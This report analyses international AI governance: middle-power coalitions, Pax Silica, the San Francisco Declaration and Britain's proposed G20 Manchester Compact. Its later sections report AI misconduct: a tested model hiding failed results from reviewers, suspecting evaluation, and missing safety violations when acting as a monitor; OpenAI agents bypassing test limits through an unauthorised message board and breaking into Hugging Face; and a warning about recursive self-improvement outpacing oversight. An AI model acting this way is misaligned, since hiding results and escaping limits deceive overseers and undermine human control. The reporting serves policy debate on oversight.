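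Leicht expects developers to enlist the US government whenever a European rule becomes too burdensome. He doubts that the EU's transparency requirements add enough to California's to justify the effort. At the UN, he sees no way for other countries to impose AI "red lines" that a major power opposes. He thinks foreign regulation works best when technical officials can establish it before politicians notice, as happened with Europe's data protection law, but that AI is now too prominent for that. He calls the ControlAI and Conjecture paper honest about how much pressure would be necessary, but says its plan gives members no way out once they commit and offers them great rewards for defecting.

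The argument about reputation concerns politics in both the United States and the middle powers. American advocates of AI safety now have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation. Organisations that announce they are using foreign laws and treaties to restrain American companies also make those measures harder to pass. In their own countries, these organisations appear to be asking governments to use their limited influence on a global cause. Leicht adds that many have been reluctant to support European data centres and models for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race, which makes them look hostile to the national interest.

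His third point is that the safety movement has limited staff and money. He would rather it worked on four problems:

- Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare.
- AI may move income from workers in a middle power to American companies that its government cannot tax, leaving it unable to compensate them.
- Uneven access to new military technology may start wars, because a country may attack while it has a temporary advantage.
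- Few governments have a serious strategy for very powerful AI, and safety researchers could help them write one.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie paper, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Their advice fits what the US government wants from its partners. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A middle power can still benefit from using American AI well, but it would be unwise to assume that the terms will always be favourable.

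Leicht is convincing about the incentives to defect and the limited supply of experts. The evidence on European regulation is less settled, because the EU has not yet issued a fine under the AI Act that would show how the US government responds. The reputational damage is also hard to measure, because American opponents of AI safety also had domestic complaints, such as the fear that safety standards were a cover for censorship. Quieter campaigns abroad might not have changed their minds.

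Middle powers also don't have to choose between resilience and influence as strictly as Leicht suggests. A health ministry cannot prepare for AI-assisted attacks without knowing what the newest models can do, and the people who test those models are best able to find out. An official who understands how models fail is useful at home and in international talks. Voters may also support incident reporting more readily as protection for their own hospitals than as a contribution to global safety. A middle power could therefore justify much of this work by its national interest, as Leicht recommends, and still help to build a norm.

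### Acting together without threats

Chatham House and Brookings are more hopeful about collective action, but mainly as a way for middle powers to keep control of how they use AI. Governments often call this aim "sovereign AI". Chatham House describes four routes to it:

- **Specialise** in one essential part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with lithography. This takes long investment, and a foreign buyer may acquire the asset, as Google did when it bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million.
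- **Align** with one superpower in return for favourable access. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first international partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. The danger is that the superpower's priorities may change.
- **Share** the cost with other countries, as EU members do with supercomputers. Members must trust one another and enforce their agreements.
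- **Hedge** by combining suppliers, as Japan does with American cloud services and its own language models. This requires expertise and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

Three of these routes could support safety norms fairly directly. A country that specialises can trade its product for access to models. One that hedges can reject a model that fails a test, because it has another supplier. Countries that share can pay for testers that none could afford alone. Countries that align get access fastest but are in the weakest position to complain, so Chatham House advises them to put the terms in writing and keep enough expertise to evaluate foreign systems.

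Brookings proposes a coalition built around Europe, Japan and South Korea that would focus on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Buyers in these sectors may care more about security and legal control than price. Public authorities in the EU alone spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If several governments promised to buy from one another's suppliers, companies could borrow against those orders and build products that no single national market would support.

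The design is more resistant to defection than the ControlAI and Conjecture plan, because countries would gain access to shared computing power, models and contracts in proportion to what they contributed, and would lose that access if they stopped contributing. Brookings contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus, which had a product, a budget and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American companies.

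Money is the larger obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Both Brookings and Liu warn against using supply chains as weapons. Liu prefers small groups of countries that make complementary parts of one product, so each depends on the others and none can easily coerce the rest. Brookings says middle powers should not use their position in the chip industry to apply pressure at all, though mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. Both proposals therefore answer Leicht's doubts about collective action without showing that a coalition could slow or redirect frontier development. They are more likely to make Washington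 hesitate before cutting off a partner than to make a Californian company delay a model.

### Coalitions led by the United States

Many middle powers have meanwhile joined US-led groups. The table compares two of these groups with a proposal from the heads of leading AI companies.

| | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Company heads' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | December 2025 | November 2026 | June 2026 |
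| Members | About two dozen | The United States and nine partners at first | None yet |
| Main subject | Supply chains for minerals, chips and models | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure | AI standards, access to models, trade in chips |
| Frontier safety | A general reference to trustworthy systems | Protection against theft | Testing, hacking and biological threats |
| China | Outside | Outside | Excluded |

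Pax Silica began with eleven countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, covers investment, supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology. It mentions frontier models as a field for business partnerships but has no commitments on testing, risk thresholds or incidents.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Pax Silica* that members of the initiative get access to shared investment opportunities, while Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and reports criticism that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada. The initiative can also be unpopular within member countries. Maxwell (2026) reports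 in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

The San Francisco Declaration goes further on security. America's partners in the declaration promised to better protect AI technology that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists these partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

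The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Preventing theft has some value for safety, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards. But the partners have also agreed to treat supply chain security as a responsibility shared with Washington, so Japan or South Korea would find it more awkward to use the supply chain against the United States. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle".

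The company heads' proposal deals most directly with frontier safety. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on hacking, bioterrorism and controlled access to frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of risks. Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could play a leading role.

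The proposal could give middle powers a part in designing tests, which neither Pax Silica nor the San Francisco Declaration does. But a standard is unlikely to be accepted globally if the coalition excludes China, and American developers could object that Chinese competitors were free to ignore it. The companies that made the proposal also have an interest in rules that they help to write and that keep Chinese rivals out. They made it only days after Washington forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, which made the United States look like an unreliable leader.

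### A voice or a side

Joining Pax Silica has so far brought its partners closer to the United States but has not given them a formal say on safety. The framework is non-binding, so they remain free to regulate AI or work with others. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which alarmed US officials, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

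The State Department's draft letter to 35 countries opposing such dual membership does not name China. Brookings points out that its wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers unconnected to China. If Washington adopted that policy, a country that joined Pax Silica could lose the freedom to build a separate safety group and get nothing on safety in return.

The United States' partners in Pax Silica could try to add AI safety to the group's work. All the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes except Canada, France and Kenya also belong to Pax Silica. These partners already know how to run joint tests, and could ask for a working group on testing and incident reports alongside the ones on supply chains. This would be a modest request from countries whose factories the United States needs. Some government would still have to approach China separately,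 preferably one that had not promised the United States to keep its distance from China.

The best time to ask for such terms is before signing. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration about two months after the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain could reasonably have asked for a written guarantee of access for the institute's testers in return for signing.

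## Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. They will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

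The G20 suits a norm on frontier AI better than most forums because the United States and China are both members. The other members are seventeen countries, the EU and the African Union, and all together they represent about half of the states in the UN. A G20 agreement could therefore pass Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point and include both critical states. But the G20 decides by consensus, and in September 2026 every member backed American-led principles that discourage creating new AI regulators.

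### Four guardrails

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the agreement:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
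- **AI for good.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three correspond to candidate norms for frontier AI: human ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent checks. The fourth is much broader, and probably helps to attract countries that care more about getting AI than about restraining it. The list omits testing before release, although outside experts could hardly check a developer's work without it. It also has no risk thresholds to define when a developer should hold a model back. Thresholds would be hard to negotiate, since in February Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause.

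The guardrails are still too vague for anyone to break. A developer could take a month to report an incident and call that quick, or choose its own experts and decide what they see. A specific enough rule would require a developer to tell a named authority within 72 hours when its model breaks into someone else's computers. Burnham has a year to make the wording that specific, and governments will probably object more as it gets more precise.

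### The letter of 29 November

Burnham based his warning on a letter written the day before by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. The letter concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the directors' judgement that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

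De Zoete and Burnikell note that companies already use AI to develop new models. They argue that if AI takes over more of that work, progress could speed up while people become less able to monitor it. They also say there is no reliable evidence that today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems. They conclude that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, but add that they "remain highly uncertain".

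*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind this. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Both figures are self-reported, and OpenAI's measures how much its researchers used the agents rather than what the agents achieved.

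METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was given access to Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. This supports the letter's account of faster progress, but AI that speeds up human researchers is still some way from being able to replace them.

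The evidence on oversight is more worrying. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that it was being examined. The institute also had it review transcripts for known safety violations, a job developers increasingly give to AI. It missed violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning of the model under review, possibly because a plausible excuse makes a bad action look acceptable.

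If the institute is right, some of the danger arises while a company is still developing a model, and testing just before release comes too late to catch it. A Compact that covered development as well as products on sale would fill a gap that the EU's AI Act may have left.

### The standards promised before Miami

Burnham also announced that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards, for governments to discuss, before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The institute did not appear to have done so by 5 December.

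An earlier document, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), gives some idea of what to expect. In October it described the practices the institute considered most urgent, in response to risks that now emerge during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as technical guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate models. The institute planned to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

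Washington is more likely to discuss voluntary standards than any other kind. The institute lists among its partners the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be its American counterpart, renamed again. If the two bodies recommended the same practices, American officials would find it harder to dismiss those practices as foreign regulation. But developers can ignore voluntary standards, and Burnham's third guardrail would achieve little if developers can turn the experts away.

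Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. Britain already has such a partnership with Canada. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries agreed in October to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and collaborate on technical standards. A similar offer to Kenya or Indonesia could win support for the Compact from governments that cannot afford their own testers, but they would still depend on Britain's access to unreleased models, which is not guaranteed.

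### The principles that the G20 already has

The US Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20's September meeting in North Carolina. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would ask members not to set up new institutions to govern AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. All the members nevertheless endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies on 2 September (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026).

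The table compares the principles with what Burnham has proposed.

| | Carolina Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Growth through innovation and wider use of technology | Human control of AI |
| Dangers that justify rules | Harms that someone has demonstrated | Also dangers that have not yet happened |
| Who oversees AI | Existing regulators in each sector, with no new AI bodies | Independent experts, not yet specified |
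| Role of developers | Work with governments to evaluate new technologies | Disclose risks, report incidents and accept outside checks |
| Status | Non-binding, backed by every G20 member | A British proposal |

They conflict most directly over when governments should act. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the principles as favouring rules for demonstrated harms over rules for hypothetical risks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the meeting that governments should not regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". Recursive self-improvement beyond human control is that kind of harm, and a government that waited for a demonstration might be too late to act.

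Sector regulators are also a poor fit for this problem. A bank regulator can tell banks how to use a model, and a medicines agency can do the same for drug companies, but neither is responsible for what happens inside a laboratory in San Francisco before anyone buys the model.

The September agreement still leaves room for much of the Compact. Burnham has not asked for a new international regulator, and existing bodies could carry out most of it. For example, members could, without breaking the agreement, ask the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to collect reports of AI failures at banks. The Board's chair had just warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

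The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) also calls for "secure, reliable, trustworthy" deployment. In a longer statement from the same meeting, G20 ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". British negotiators could point out that a risk-based rule normally applies before harm occurs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the longer statement's six pillars, one of which concerns AI standards and could include the institute's work.

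Some guardrails would be easier to include in the compact than others. Incident reporting deals with harm that has already happened, needs no new regulator, and resembles what President Trump's AI task force already demands of developers. Governments could accept independent verification if each chose an existing body to do it. They would easily endorse human control as a general principle, since no government wants an AI it cannot stop. A limit on how far companies may automate AI research would be the hardest to include, although it most directly addresses the danger described in the letter.

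The principles have barely restrained their signatories so far. The EU backed them a month after its AI Office gained the power to fine developers, and within weeks the European Commission was threatening to recall models. Britain could likewise sign in Miami and still press for more in Manchester. However, Stan points out that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. If leaders formally adopt the principles in Miami, as the American hosts intend, a government that dislikes the Compact will be able to cite them against it.

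### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Burnham's announcement named no government that had agreed to support the Compact. Chatham House considers both powers' support essential, so their conduct this year is the best guide to the Compact's prospects.

Washington has opposed international bodies more consistently than it has opposed safety work. For example, it voted against the UN's scientific panel but restored British testers' access to new models. It may therefore accept a shared set of practices that leaves enforcement to each government, but it is unlikely to accept anything that looks like foreign supervision of an American company.

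China also supported the Carolina Principles. TechRepublic suggests that both powers gain from weak outside constraints because each wants to protect its companies' market position. That is plausible, but China also gives up little by signing non-binding principles, and the first two guardrails are close to the concerns about loss of control that Xi Jinping expressed in July. Independent verification would be harder for China, whose government has released little about how its developers test their models, especially if the experts came from a British institute that works closely with American officials.

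An understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump would help the Compact more than any number of other endorsements. Xi's 2024 statement with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons is a precedent. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington in September 2026, but the British announcement two months later did not cite any American–Chinese agreement on AI that the Compact could build on.

In September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" between governments, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That role became harder to claim in November, when Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. Ireland, by contrast, had an easier time with Moscow over nuclear weapons because it was neutral. Britain's advantage is its technical knowledge, and Britain would be a more useful broker if Chinese testers could see and question the work behind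 its proposals.

### Do crises make agreement easier?

Governments sometimes agree after a disaster on things they had refused for years. The financial crisis of 2008 is the most relevant case for the G20. At a summit in London in April 2009, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to help countries coordinate their financial rules better. They could act quickly because all their countries were losing money, and because the new board could take over the staff and membership of an existing forum.

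In March, Chatham House (2026) applied this thinking to AI. It argued that a crisis could break the deadlock over global governance, but that governments would have to prepare for one. They would need diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines, networks of experts who already know one another, and ways for private companies to share what they know, since they hold most of the data on AI's capabilities and failures. It also warned of panic, misinformation and blaming the wrong culprit.

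Several events this year tested the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had earlier got round the limits on a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, a senior EU commissioner, raised the dangers of rogue models at the G20 meeting in North Carolina. The G20 ministers therefore knew about these dangers when they agreed to avoid new AI regulators.

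More capable models initially made governments more protective. In September, for example, the White House asked that new models be kept from British testers, after Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The San Francisco Declaration was a form of cooperation, but its aim was to keep AI technology from rivals.

Late in November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Within about a week of the attack, Burnham announced the four guardrails, a cabinet committee on AI and a review of every department's cyber defences.

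The attack made AI risk a more urgent subject in Britain, but it is weak evidence for the Compact's central claim. Burnham cited it before investigators had finished their work, so the government risked the misattribution that Chatham House had warned about. Even if the attackers used AI, people were directing it. The attack therefore supports keeping dangerous tools away from criminals, but it shows little about whether an AI system might escape its developers' control. The July break-in is better evidence of that risk, though it affected most people in Britain less.

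So far, these incidents have changed national policy more than they have changed international agreements. Unlike the 2008 banking collapse, none of them damaged both the United States and China at once or pointed to an obvious remedy, though a worse incident might. The preparations Chatham House recommends would be useful even without a crisis, and Britain could start on several of them without waiting for consensus. For instance, a hotline for AI incidents between national testing bodies would not commit any country to a new regulator.

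### A host without a frontier AI law

Britain has no law on frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces this to a 2022 policy under which existing regulators govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. This approach is close to what the Carolina Principles recommend. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will now put an international agreement ahead of dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament.

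There are reasonable arguments for that order. A British law could not cover most of the research that worries the institute, and passing one first might create conflicts with whatever the G20 agrees. But other governments will ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory. In the campaign to ban landmines, Canada and its partners could promise to give up their own mines before asking other countries to do so.

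Britain's institute also cannot insist on seeing a model. For example, the Commons business committee asked for the full version of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding the details made METR's work hard for others to verify.

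Anyone who worries about AI research moving too fast has a reason to keep methods of accelerating it private, which makes the refusal easier to defend. But material can be kept from the public and still be shared in confidence. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had given one independent organisation access, which is more than most developers do, but then decided by itself who else could check the result. The third guardrail needs a rule about who can see such material, perhaps one that gives a national institute confidential access.

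British officials have also sent companies a mixed message. Burnham wants experts to be able to check developers, but the institute promised in its October document not to mandate anything. Matt Clifford, who had previously advised the prime minister on AI, planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Onwurah saw this as a clear conflict of interest. Other governments may want experts to have fewer ties to the developers they check.

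Parliament could remove part of this objection before November 2027. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services, data centres and some IT firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A similar duty on frontier developers operating in Britain would be modest, and would let Burnham offer the G20 a rule his own country already followed.

### Consensus or a smaller group

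Any G20 member can block a text, including Russia, which the hosts of the Seoul summit on military AI did not invite. The easiest way to get everyone to sign is to remove whatever anyone dislikes, as India did in New Delhi. A Compact that affirmed human control without naming any duties would probably get through, and Burnham would be under pressure to call it a success.

The alternative is to go ahead with the countries that are willing. In September, Australia joined 22 states in a declaration that proposed compulsory checks before a model's launch, independent evaluation and sharing of information on serious incidents. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* that the declaration set no common rules or penalties, though it is still more specific than Burnham's guardrails. But 23 countries are only 12% of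 the UN's members, and even a much larger group would leave out most of the world's AI computing power unless the United States joined.

Burnham could seek a short G20 text on human control and incident reporting and, at the same time, invite a smaller group to adopt precise standards. Governments did something similar at Bletchley when they issued a separate statement on testing. The smaller agreement would keep detail that consensus might remove, and its members could cite the G20 text when asking American and Chinese developers to follow the standards. But a reluctant government could sign the easier G20 text and ignore the standards.

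Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the institute estimated in February, it will grow almost sixfold between Burnham's speech and the summit. Britain could use the AI summit in Geneva next June to agree on reporting and testing methods sooner, including with governments outside the G20.
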